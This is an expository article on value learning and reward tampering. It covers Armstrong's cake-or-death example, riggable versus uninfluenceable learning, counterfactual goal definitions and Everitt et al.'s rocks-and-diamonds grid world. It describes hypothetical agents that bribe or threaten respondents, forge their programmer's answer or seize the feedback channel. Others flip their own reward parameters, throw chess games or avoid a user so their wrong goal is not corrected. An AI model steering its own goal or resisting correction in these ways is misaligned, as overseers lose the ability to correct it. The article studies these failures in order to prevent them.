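# Defining an AI's values by past facts or counterfactuals, beyond the agent's influence

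## Why an agent that learns its goal may steer what it learns

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which a system infers the goal it should pursue, instead of being given it in full by its designers. It is appealing because people are bad at writing down their goals. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the difficulty with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then accidentally turned his food and his daughter to gold. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that because nobody can say concretely what "beneficial behavior" is, builders of machines smarter than people need agents that reliably learn what to value. One current form of value learning is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers what reward they are pursuing. *Learning the Preferences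 of a Learning Agent* (2026) extends the method to people who are still learning how to get what they want.

Unlike a goal written in advance, a learned goal depends partly on future evidence, which the system's own actions help to shape. If some evidence would lead to an easier goal than other evidence would, the system may have reason to produce that evidence. One family of proposals tries to remove this reason by defining the goal through something the system's actions cannot change, such as a fact already in place before the system starts or what would have happened had the system never acted.

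### Utility functions, policies and expected utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. A *utility function* assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes; *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes it as encoding value for states of affairs. A *reward function* plays the same role in the formal models of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define it as a map from complete histories to real numbers. A history is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations, $a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_n o_n$. A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each possible next action after any history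 so far.

Actions rarely have certain results, so the agent compares options by their expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose a delivery robot can take a main road that always works, for a utility of 6, or a shortcut that has a utility of 10 when it works but fails one time in five, for a utility of 0. The shortcut's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so an expected-utility maximiser takes it. Saying that such an agent "prefers" something or has a "motive" means only that this calculation ranks one option above another.

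### Learning values with values already in place

Learning facts causes no special trouble for an agent of this kind. An agent that values a warm room gains nothing by breaking the thermometer, since that won't heat the room and a false reading will only lead to worse decisions. Armstrong (2015) argued in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that learning values is different, because the agent's existing values affect how willingly it learns new ones. A designer can't avoid this by starting with an agent that has no motives, since it would have no motive to learn.

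Armstrong calls the resulting failure *motivated value selection*, in which the agent manipulates the process that selects its values. He lists ways to do this in a simple setup where the agent asks people questions. It could pick whom to ask, or wait until they are tired. It could use leading questions, or choose between two versions of a moral dilemma that are formally similar but draw different reactions. At the extreme, it could bribe or threaten a respondent, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers it scores highest.

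All this requires the agent to act while it is still learning. Armstrong and colleagues point out that designers have usually kept learning and acting separate, and the pitfalls they study appear when an agent learns its reward function and maximises it at the same time. Human feedback then becomes a target for optimisation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the same concern about systems that estimate a person's well-being from behaviour, feedback and language while their own design shapes that person's later preferences and beliefs. It proposes restricting which policies the system may use rather than changing what defines the goal.

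### Cake or death

Armstrong illustrates the problem with an example from an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch. An agent is unsure whether correct values favour baking people cakes or killing them, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. Its two candidate utility functions are $u_c$, the number of cakes, and $u_d$, the number of deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it may ask a programmer which utility function is right, and the answer will remove all its uncertainty about this.

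Write $w$ for a possible world (a full course of events), $e$ for the evidence so far, $a$ for an action, and $C(u)$ for the statement that $u$ is the correct utility function. The agent picks the action that maximises

$$\sum_{w} P(w \mid e, a) \sum_{u} u(w)\, P(C(u) \mid w).$$

The inner sum scores each world by the candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely each is to be correct *in that world*. If the agent has no idea what the programmer will say, the formula works well and the agent asks. Asking leads half the time to one cake, scored by $u_c$ alone, and half the time to three deaths, scored by $u_d$ alone, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If the agent does not ask, it stays evenly split between the two utility functions and causes three deaths, for an expected utility of only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

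The agent declines to ask if its formula uses $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the probability of correctness given only the present evidence and the action, instead of $P(C(u) \mid w)$. It then scores every future by today's even split. The single cake in the "cake" branch counts for 0.5 and the three deaths in the "death" branch for 1.5, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5. The agent resists learning because it judges its future conduct by values it will no longer hold. Armstrong calls this the naive version of the problem.

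His sophisticated version keeps the correct formula. Suppose the agent has deduced from earlier observations that the programmer will answer "cake". If it asks, it will certainly make one cake, for a utility of 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly divided between cake and death, and three deaths have an expected utility of 1.5. The agent therefore kills three people, even though it knows that asking would have led it to make a cake instead. If it could instead make three cakes or one death, asking would be worth 3 and not asking 1.5, so it would give up something of value to hear an answer it can already predict.

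A sound reasoner about facts never ends up in this position, because someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince them should already be convinced today. Armstrong applies the same rule to values as "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action the agent can take may change the *expected* probability that a given utility function is correct. Asking may still move that probability from one half to zero or one, as long as the two results are equally likely.

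An agent can satisfy this rule and still avoid information about its values. Suppose it knows that it can make three of one thing and one of the other, but not yet which is which. It will find out before acting and make three of the easier thing, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source offers to tell it that the moral option is the harder one. After hearing this, it would make one of the harder thing, for a utility of 1, so it avoids the source. Cake and death remain equally likely to be the moral option throughout, so the rule is satisfied. Armstrong therefore requires the balance to hold conditional on any fact. He grants that nobody knows how to build such an agent in general and that the condition may be too strong to be useful. Later work replaced it with the formal tests of unriggable and uninfluenceable learning.

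### Definition and evidence

The problem with the sophisticated version is that the programmer's answer makes one set of values correct. Until she answers, there is no fact about the agent's goal beyond the even split, and the agent can keep it that way by staying silent.

The *definition* of the true utility function determines which function is the true one, while the *evidence* is what the agent observes about it. Suppose the agent's true utility function is defined as the one the programmer settled on yesterday. Her answer today is then only evidence of that choice. An agent that can predict she will say "cake" is already certain that she chose cake. It will bake one cake whether or not it asks, so it gains nothing by not asking.

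The contrast is starker if the agent can forge the answer. Go back to the agent that cannot predict what she will say, and add a third option, in which it seizes the channel and sends itself the message "death". The same arithmetic gives these expected utilities:

| What the agent does | Her answer defines the goal | Her answer reports yesterday's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 2 | 2 |
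| Does not ask | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Forges the answer "death" | 3 | 1.5 |

If her answer defines the goal, forgery is the best option on the list, because it replaces the agent's goal with one that the agent can satisfy three times over. If her answer is a report, forgery is worth exactly as much as never asking, because the agent learns nothing from a message it wrote itself and has destroyed information that was worth half a unit to it. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes the informal ideal that learning about values should be the same as learning objective facts about the universe.

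Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, reach a general version of this result for agents that treat the intended reward function as a fixed unknown. Such an agent cannot tamper with its true goal. Under stated assumptions, its only reason to influence what users tell it is to make their data more informative. This is an improvement, but the agent might still forcefully interrogate a user to learn more about their preferences. The result also depends on how well the agent understands its evidence. The forger in the table scores 1.5 only because it knows that a forged message is worthless, and an agent with a poor model of how messages relate to intentions could mislead itself.

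### Three envelopes

Armstrong and colleagues sum up the issue with three instructions that someone might give a new agent about an envelope containing a reward function.

The agent might be told to maximise the reward described by the note that was in the envelope an hour ago. If it obeys properly, it can't change its goal. It can learn what the goal is by opening the envelope, looking for copies or questioning whoever wrote the note. Burning the note or swapping it for another would only make the goal harder to discover.

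If the order instead refers to the reward that the envelope *will* contain in an hour, the protection disappears, because the agent can write the contents itself. Whatever it writes becomes its goal, so it does best to write something it can satisfy easily.

The agent could instead be told to maximise the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. Although that hour is still in the future, the agent gains nothing by writing a note and putting it in the real envelope, because the note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there. To learn that, the agent has to study the person who would have done the writing and the circumstances they would have written in.

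Safety therefore depends on whether the agent's actions can affect the defining fact, and the fact's date is a poor guide to that. Two of the instructions concern a future hour, but only one of them gives the agent a reason to commit forgery. An agent that "properly obeys" must also do the considerable work of identifying the right envelope, and in the last case the right hypothetical, from its own model of the world. A learning process that the agent can't steer can still give it a bad goal. *reward function learning the learning process* gives the example of a household robot that finds out what the adult in the house wants and then does the opposite. Its learning process is just as safe from the robot's influence as one that obeys the adult.

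### Reading a causal graph

Researchers often check for this kind of influence by drawing a causal graph. Each node stands for something that can vary, such as an action, the state of the world, the contents of an envelope or the reward. An arrow from one node to another means the first may directly affect the second. In the version Everitt and colleagues use, squares mark the agent's decisions, diamonds mark what it maximises and circles mark everything else. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

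A *directed path* is a route that follows the direction of the arrows. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Influencing a node can therefore be an instrumental goal only if the node is on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to its reward.

Some path from the agent's action to its reward has to exist, or the agent would have no reason to do anything. The designer wants that path to run through the state of the world. For example, the agent bakes a cake, and the reward function scores the cake. The future envelope adds a second path, from the action to the note, then to the reward function, then to the reward. The past envelope lacks this second path because there is no arrow from the action to the note as it stood an hour ago. The counterfactual envelope lacks it too, because the defining note belongs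 to a course of events in which the agent takes no actions.

Everitt and colleagues show the unwanted path in a small grid world where the intended task is to push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. One number sets the reward for each rock and another sets the reward for each diamond, and at the start the reward for rocks is wrongly set higher. The agent can visit the user to have the numbers corrected, but it can also flip either number by standing on that number's tile. An ordinary reward maximiser that plays optimally sets both numbers to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. An agent that treats the user's intention as a fixed unknown, and knows that the user's correction is trustworthy, goes to the user as soon as it can and then collects diamonds.

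In these graphs, the agent's action can also affect the evidence it later reads, which guides its later actions, which affect the reward. This is a directed path from action to reward through the evidence, but it passes through the agent's later choices. If every path from an observation to the reward passes through those choices, the agent's only reason to influence that observation is to make it more informative about something else.

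A graph can only rule out motives. If no directed path runs from the action to the reward function, the agent cannot gain by causally changing that function. If a path does exist, the action may still have no influence along it, because an arrow marks only a possible effect. The conclusion also depends on the graph's accuracy, since each missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If a designer leaves out the arrow from the agent's conversation to the person writing the note, they will wrongly conclude that the agent has no motive to persuade that person to write down an easier goal.

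## The formal test: riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

If a causal graph shows a path from the agent's actions to its reward function, the probabilities along that path determine whether the agent has anything to gain by influencing it. Armstrong and colleagues defined two tests for this. A learning process is *unriggable* if its expected result is the same whatever policy the agent follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes.

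### The model

The agent takes exactly $n$ actions and receives an observation after each one. Its history after $m$ actions and observations is $h_m$, so a complete history is $h_n$. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history and action. The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior* $\xi$, which assigns a probability to each environment in a set $\mathcal{M}$. After the history $h_m$, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of $\mu$ to $P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$.

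A *learning process* $\rho$ gives the probability $P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$ that $R$ is the right reward function after the complete history $h_n$. The name is generous, because a rule that lets the agent write its own reward function also fits this definition, and so does a rule that returns the same function every time. The agent knows the rule and picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \xi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R(h_n).$$

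This has the same form as the correct formula in the cake-or-death problem, with histories in place of worlds. The reward functions that a history selects also score that history, including the actions that led to their selection.

Since a reward function is just a list of numbers, one for each complete history, reward functions can be averaged. An even split between two of them gives a third function, which assigns each history the midpoint of their two scores. In general, the average reward function after $h_n$ is

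$$e_\rho(h_n) = \sum_{R} P(R \mid h_n, \rho)\, R.$$

The agent's choices depend on the learning process only through this average.

The paper's running example is a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child takes one action, asking the mother ($M$) or the father ($F$), and hears "banker" ($B$) or "doctor" ($D$). After "banker" the reward function is certainly $R_B$, which gives 10 on every history, and after "doctor" it is certainly $R_D$, which gives 1. There are four possible environments, $\mu_{BB}$, $\mu_{BD}$, $\mu_{DB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$, where the first subscript is the mother's answer and the second is the father's.

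### The two definitions

Ideally, the environment alone would fix the reward function. Let $\eta$ be a rule of that kind, which gives a probability $P(R \mid \eta, \mu)$ for each reward function in each environment. The agent sees only histories, so it has to work out which environment it is probably in and apply the rule to that. The process $\rho$ is uninfluenceable, given the prior $\xi$, if some $\eta$ satisfies

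$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

for every reward function and every complete history. The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with which $\mu$. Armstrong (2020), in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, matched this condition with the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which the user's true reward function is a separate hidden quantity. From the agent's perspective, he argued, that quantity is essentially part of the environment.

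Unriggability is a condition on averages. The process is unriggable for $\xi$ if, for every history so far $h_m$, the quantity

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi)\, e_\rho(h_n)$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

To see why uninfluenceable processes pass this test, take the expected probability of some reward function $R$ and substitute the formula for an uninfluenceable process:

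$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi).$$

The right-hand side follows because the agent's future beliefs about the environment must average out to its present beliefs, provided that its choice of policy is not evidence about the environment. The right-hand side does not depend on the policy $\pi$, so no policy can change the expected probability of any reward function, or the expected average.

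For an unriggable process, the next observation may change the average reward function, but its expected value after that observation equals its current value. This is Armstrong's "conservation of expected ethics", with the added requirement that it hold after every possible history.

### Two parents and three priors

Both tests depend on the prior as well as on the learning process. The child's rule for learning from its parents passes both tests, one or neither, depending on what the child initially believes about its parents.

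| What the child believes | Expected result of asking the mother | Expected result of asking the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Uninfluenceable |
| All four environments are equally likely | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | Unriggable but influenceable |
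| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | Riggable |

If the parents agree, only $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{DD}$ are possible. The rule $\eta$ assigns $R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$ and $R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$, and the child can find out which environment it is in by asking either parent.

With four equally likely environments, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the child cannot shift the expected result. But no $\eta$ can reproduce the process. If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$, and $R_B$ is certain. The average of two probabilities can be 1 only if both are 1, so $\eta$ must give $R_B$ probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BD}$ or $\mu_{DD}$, and $R_D$ is certain. By the same reasoning, $\eta$ must also give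 $R_D$ probability 1 in $\mu_{BD}$, which is a contradiction. When the parents disagree, there is no fact about the right career until the child picks a parent to ask.

In the last row, the child already knows what each parent will say, so choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career, and the child learns nothing from the answer. Asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1.

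### Worse by every candidate's standard

A riggable process can do more damage than leading the agent to an easy goal. Suppose the known disagreement remains, but asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions.

| The child's action | Score under $R_B$ | Score under $R_D$ | Function the answer selects | Value to the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother | 9 | 0 | $R_B$ | 9 |
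| Asks the father | 10 | 1 | $R_D$ | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point under either function. The child asks the mother anyway, because it compares the 9 it would get as a banker with the 1 it would get as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy does this relative to another if, under every reward function the process might select, every history it could produce scores lower than every history the other could produce.

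*Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes the same failure, and a reader's comment on the post gives a more troubling case. Designers arrange the candidate reward functions so that asking a person's permission always scores higher than acting without it. A robot is deciding whether to give someone heroin. If it administers the drug without asking, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn a function that gives 5 for administering heroin and 7 for asking first. If it asks, the person will say no, and it will learn a function that gives −1 for administering the drug and 1 for asking. Asking scores higher under both functions, but the robot administers the heroin because it expects to get 5 for doing so and only 1 for asking.

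If a learning process is unriggable, an agent that maximises value never chooses a policy that another policy beats with certainty under every candidate reward function. Suppose it did. For each function, there would be a threshold that the better policy's reward always exceeds and the chosen policy's reward never reaches. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead on average to the same mixture of functions, and therefore to the same average threshold. The better policy would then have the higher value, so the agent would not have chosen the other.

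The words "with certainty" matter because an unriggable agent may reasonably choose an action that scores lower on average than an alternative under every candidate function. Suppose two functions are equally likely to be right, and the agent can find out which one is and pursue it. This plan scores 1 under the right function and −2 under the other, while doing nothing scores 0 under both. Before the agent finds out, the plan's expected score under each function is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The agent should still go ahead, because the loss always falls on the function that turns out to be wrong. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* defends this kind of choice.

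Armstrong and colleagues prove in Theorem 7 that a learning process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate function with another and leaves the rules of evidence unchanged. It must also preserve mixtures, so the replacement for an even split between two functions is an even split between their replacements.

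The proof constructs the bad case. Suppose that, at some point, action $a$ leads to the average function $R_1$ and action $a'$ leads to a different one, $R_2$. Choose replacements that all give one point less after $a$ than after $a'$. The replacement for $R_1$ gives 1 after $a$ and 2 after $a'$, and the replacement for $R_2$ gives −1 after $a$ and 0 after $a'$. If the agent takes $a$, the replacement for $R_1$ applies and it gets 1. If it takes $a'$, the replacement for $R_2$ applies and it gets 0. The agent therefore takes $a$, even though every replacement function gives one point more for $a'$.

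A riggable process need not cause such a loss with its actual reward functions. If asking the mother carried no extra penalty, the child would still rig its career but would sacrifice nothing under $R_B$ or $R_D$. By the theorem, the structure of the process offers no protection, so only the particular choice of reward functions protects the child.

### Manipulation that leaves the average unchanged

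Unriggability stops the agent from pushing towards a favourite goal, but the agent can still settle which goal it has by arbitrary means. *Rigged reward learning* gives the example of a domestic robot that expects its owner to arrive in an hour and set a switch to "tidy" or "cook", with equal odds. The robot could set the switch at random now, which would keep the odds the same and give it an extra hour to work towards a known goal.

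The post explains the motive by plotting the highest reward the robot could expect if it had to act on $q$, the probability that cooking is right, without ever learning more. For each fixed plan, the expected reward is a straight line in $q$. The robot can choose the best plan at each point, so the curve follows the highest of these lines and can only bend upwards. A straight line joining the two ends of the curve gives the expected reward if the robot learns the answer immediately, without losing any reward. Wherever this line lies above the curve, the robot gains by becoming certain, and it gains just as much from tossing a coin as from hearing its owner's decision. A slope in the curve, by contrast, gives the robot a reason to rig the answer.

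The robot at least ends up with a goal its owner might have chosen for that day. Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the agent reverses the designer's intention every time. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, it plays white, with a reward function $R_{\text{white}}$ that gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black, with $R_{\text{black}} = 1 - R_{\text{white}}$. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without changing the sides.

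Each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing a competitive game on purpose is much easier than winning it. Whichever color it plays, it is now rewarded when its opponent wins, so it throws every game, although the designer wanted it to play chess to win.

Ryan Carey, commenting on Armstrong's comparison of the two formalisms, suggested an analogy to drug trials. A drug can have no average effect because it helps half the patients and harms the other half. Unriggability resembles a zero average effect of the agent's decision on its reward function, and uninfluenceability a zero effect in each individual case. In the chess example, the swap changes the reward function whichever way the coin lands, but the two changes cancel out on average.

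### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Despite this gap, the paper's Theorem 4 shows that for any process $\rho$ that is unriggable for $\xi$, there is a matching uninfluenceable process $\rho'$, with its own set of environments $\mathcal{M}'$ and prior $\xi'$. After any history and action, $\xi'$ gives every observation the same probability as $\xi$ does. After any complete history, $\rho$ and $\rho'$ have the same average reward function. The set $\mathcal{M}'$ can always be the set of all deterministic environments, in which each sequence of actions leads to exactly one sequence of observations.

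The child with four equally likely environments shows how this works. The original environments are enough here, but they need new reward functions:

| Environment | New reward function | Score when $R_B = 10$ and $R_D = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents say "banker" | $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$ | 14.5 |
| The parents disagree, either way round | $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$ | 5.5 |
| Both parents say "doctor" | $\tfrac32 R_D - \tfrac12 R_B$ | −3.5 |

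If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it is equally likely to be in $\mu_{BB}$ or $\mu_{BD}$. The average of the new functions is

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D\right) + \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D\right) = R_B,$$

or in numbers, (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If it asks the father and hears "doctor", it averages 5.5 and −3.5 and gets 1, which is the score under $R_D$. The other two histories work the same way.

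The construction starts from the child's initial average, $\tfrac12 R_B + \tfrac12 R_D$. For each parent, it adds the shift that the parent's answer would cause, which is $\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$ for "banker" and $-\tfrac12(R_B - R_D)$ for "doctor". In $\mu_{BB}$ the two shifts add up, and in $\mu_{BD}$ they cancel. A child who has asked only the mother knows the mother's shift, but the father's shift still averages to zero because the process is unriggable. The child's average is therefore the same as in the original process.

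The theorem guarantees only that some hidden fact would fit the numbers, not that the parents' answers were about that fact. No parent recommended $\tfrac32 R_B - \tfrac12 R_D$, which counts success as a doctor against the child. The new functions are also not unique, since assigning $2R_B$ to $\mu_{BB}$, $2R_D$ to $\mu_{DD}$ and zero to the other two environments works equally well.

The new description also doesn't remove any manipulation. The agent's behaviour depends only on the average reward function, so its optimal policy is the same under both descriptions. The chess example has an uninfluenceable equivalent too, with two equally likely worlds. In the first, the coin lands heads if the agent leaves the reward functions alone and tails if it swaps them, so the agent always ends up with $R_{\text{white}}$. In the second, the coin does the reverse, so the agent always ends up with $R_{\text{black}}$.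 The agent's goal is now a fixed fact about the world, and its action affects only which side it plays. It still makes the swap, gets the side opposed to its goal, and loses on purpose.

Armstrong and colleagues need even stranger worlds for a variant of the career example. The parents write down their answers, the child picks a parent, and then the child sees both answers, although only the chosen parent's counts. The child now knows which of the four environments it is in. In $\mu_{BD}$ it ends with $R_B$ if it picked the mother and $R_D$ if it picked the father, so no assignment of reward functions to the four environments can work. The theorem still holds because $\mathcal{M}'$ may include twelve impossible environments in which the child's choice changes what the parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets probability 1/16, and the impossible ones balance so that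 the child expects the same observations as before.

The uninfluenceability test is thus only as good as the list of environments it uses. If a designer includes environments in which the agent's choices change what people wrote earlier, a learning process can pass the test and still allow every manipulation it did before.

### A ghost and a diary

The post *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* describes a more intuitive equivalent for the career example, with a robot as the child. A ghost has an opinion about the robot's career. Once the robot chooses which parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own opinion. There are only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the process is uninfluenceable because the robot hears the same opinion whichever parent it asks.

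The robot can't tell ordinary parents from haunted ones by asking a single question, as long as $\mu_{BD}$ and $\mu_{DB}$ are equally likely. The same condition makes the original process unriggable. The probability of hearing "banker" is $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{BD})$ from the mother and $P(\mu_{BB}) + P(\mu_{DB})$ from the father, and these are equal exactly when $P(\mu_{BD}) = P(\mu_{DB})$.

With ordinary parents, such a match is a coincidence, and new information can easily break it. Suppose the robot finds the father's diary and becomes 90% sure that he will say "doctor", but still thinks the mother is equally likely to give either answer. Asking her is worth 5.5 and asking him is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the robot now has a reason to avoid asking him. If it had found the ghost's diary instead, the value of asking either parent would have fallen to 1.9, and the robot would still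 have no reason to prefer one to the other. According to the post, a process that stays unriggable when the agent gains extra information is uninfluenceable.

The formal definition covers this case, because it requires the average to be independent of policy after *every* possible history. If the robot might read the diary before it asks, the process is riggable from the start. A designer who relies on unriggability alone must therefore know everything the agent could come across before it finishes learning.

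Armstrong and colleagues also show, in an appendix, how to force a process to be unriggable by arithmetic. Suppose one button fixes the reward function as $R$, and another lets a fair coin choose between $R$ and $R'$. With the first button as the default, their method compensates for the second by adding the difference between the two expected results, $R - \tfrac12(R + R')$, to whichever function the coin selects. The agent then gets $\tfrac32 R - \tfrac12 R'$ if the coin selects $R$ and $\tfrac12 R + \tfrac12 R'$ if it selects $R'$. These average to $R$, so pressing the second button no longer changes the expected result. However, if the coin selects $R$, the agent now has a reason to work against $R'$, which it did not have in the original design.

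### Facts in the initial state

Armstrong had earlier used a stricter definition, under which learning about the reward function means learning about the world's initial state. *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) sets out the mathematics. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, models a world whose state is hidden from the agent. Each action moves the world to a new state, possibly at random, and the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state.

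Let $P(h_t)$ be the probability, after history $h_t$, that a given reward function is correct. Armstrong calls the learning process *pure* if this probability has the form

$$P(h_t) = \sum_{s} p_s\, \mu^*(s_0 = s \mid h_t),$$

where each $p_s$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The factor $\mu^*(s_0 = s \mid h_t)$ is the probability, given the history, that the world began in state $s$. The agent can learn which state that was, but it has no control over the constants.

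This seems to exclude anything that chance decides later, such as what the robot's owner will choose in an hour. Armstrong avoids this by moving all the chance to the beginning. The initial state includes a randomly chosen table of what would happen next for each state, action and turn, so everything afterwards is deterministic. Armstrong proves that this conversion works for every POMDP over any fixed number of turns, but it can produce far more states than necessary. In one example with five states, the general construction produces 488,281,250 states when eight would be enough.

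The owner's future choice can then count as a fact about the initial state, as long as nothing the robot does affects it. The table has one entry for that choice and another for how the switch would land if the robot set it at random. A process that uses only the owner's choice is pure, because it learns about a single entry. If it also uses the random setting, the robot's action determines which entry counts. In initial states where the two entries differ, no constant $p_s$ can be right for both actions.

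The definition is stricter because $\mu^*$ has to be *counterfactually equivalent* to the original world. Two worlds are equivalent if no single agent could tell them apart from its actions and observations. They are counterfactually equivalent if several agents, sharing one table of dice rolls and acting differently, couldn't tell them apart by comparing their actions and observations.

Suppose one twin asks the mother and the other asks the father. If all four environments are equally likely, there is a one in four chance that the mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor". If the parents have agreed in advance, this never happens. A child who can ask only one parent cannot tell the two cases apart.

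The same distinction shows up when a single agent asks what would have happened if it had acted differently. *counterfactuals on pomdp* defines the probability of an alternative history $h_m$, given that the agent actually saw $h_n$ and that the two histories share the beginning $h_t$, as

$$\sum_{s} \mu(s_t = s \mid h_n)\, \mu(h_m \mid h_t, s_t = s).$$

The agent uses its observations to infer the hidden state at the point where the histories diverge, then works out what would have followed from that state under other actions. Suppose a child asks the mother and hears "banker". The probability that the father would also have said "banker" is one half if the four environments were initially equally likely, and 1 if the parents were certain to agree.

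Theorem 4 preserves only what a single agent would see, so it can replace two independent parents with one ghost. The earlier definition doesn't allow this, because the twins could detect the replacement. It also rules out the coefficient $\tfrac32$ in the relabelled rewards, since every $p_s$ must be a probability. Armstrong also proves that every deterministic world counterfactually equivalent to the original gives the same set of pure processes, so a designer can't make a process pass by picking a convenient world. The redescribed chess game fails because it isn't counterfactually equivalent to the original. If the coin really lands the same way whatever the agent does, two agents sharing one toss would never see it land heads for the one that left the reward functions alone and tails for the one that swapped them. In the redescribed game, they would see this half the time.

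## Which existing schemes leave the definition in the agent's future

The formal definitions need a prior and a complete list of environments, and nobody can write these down for a language model or a household robot. For a rougher test that needs only a description of the design, a designer can ask what fixes the agent's goal, when that happens, and whether the agent's objective covers what happens after that. A scheme leaves the definition in the agent's future if the agent acts before its goal is final and its objective judges outcomes by that final goal.

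Whether an agent gains by tampering with the definition depends on its objective as well as the timing. In the future envelope example, forging a note gains the agent nothing if its work ends after half an hour, or if it scores everything by the note in the envelope now. Like a causal graph, this test shows only where tampering is possible.

### Rocks and diamonds

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world of Everitt and colleagues, where the agent is meant to gather diamonds, the reward at each time step is

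$$R_t = \theta_d \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta_r \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each parameter is either +1 or −1. At the start $\theta_r$ is +1 and $\theta_d$ is −1, which is the wrong way round. As before, the agent can visit the user to have both corrected, or flip either one itself. Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and the goal area has room for all three. The agent's first move determines which reward function will guide its later actions, and therefore what ends up in the goal area.

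| Opening move | What the agent later gathers | Score by the function then in force | Score by the starting function | Score if the agent assumes it will gather rocks regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the parameters alone | Two rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Visits the user | One diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Flips the diamond parameter | Everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A standard reinforcement learning agent chooses actions using the first score column, so it flips the diamond parameter. Whichever reward function is in force later defines its goal, its actions can change that function, and its objective includes the later rewards.

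The other two score columns are for agents that judge every plan by the reward function they have now. Everitt and colleagues call this design *current-reward-function optimisation* and trace it to Schmidhuber's 2007 proposal for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The function that scores the plan is already in place when the agent chooses, so the agent can't make a plan score higher by changing a later function.

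The agent may still care about later functions, because they will guide its later actions. An agent that plans around such changes expects that visiting the user will lead to a diamond and no rocks in the goal area, which its present function scores at −1. It therefore avoids the user and the parameter tiles and gathers rocks. This agent has no incentive to switch to an easier goal, but it also resists having a wrong goal corrected.

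An agent that ignores later changes to its function plans as if its present one will guide all its future actions, so all three opening moves look equally good, apart from any time they waste. The agent takes the shortest way to the rocks, which leads through the user's square, and the user corrects its parameters. From then on, it gathers diamonds. This success depends on the layout, because the agent neither avoids the user nor looks for them. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

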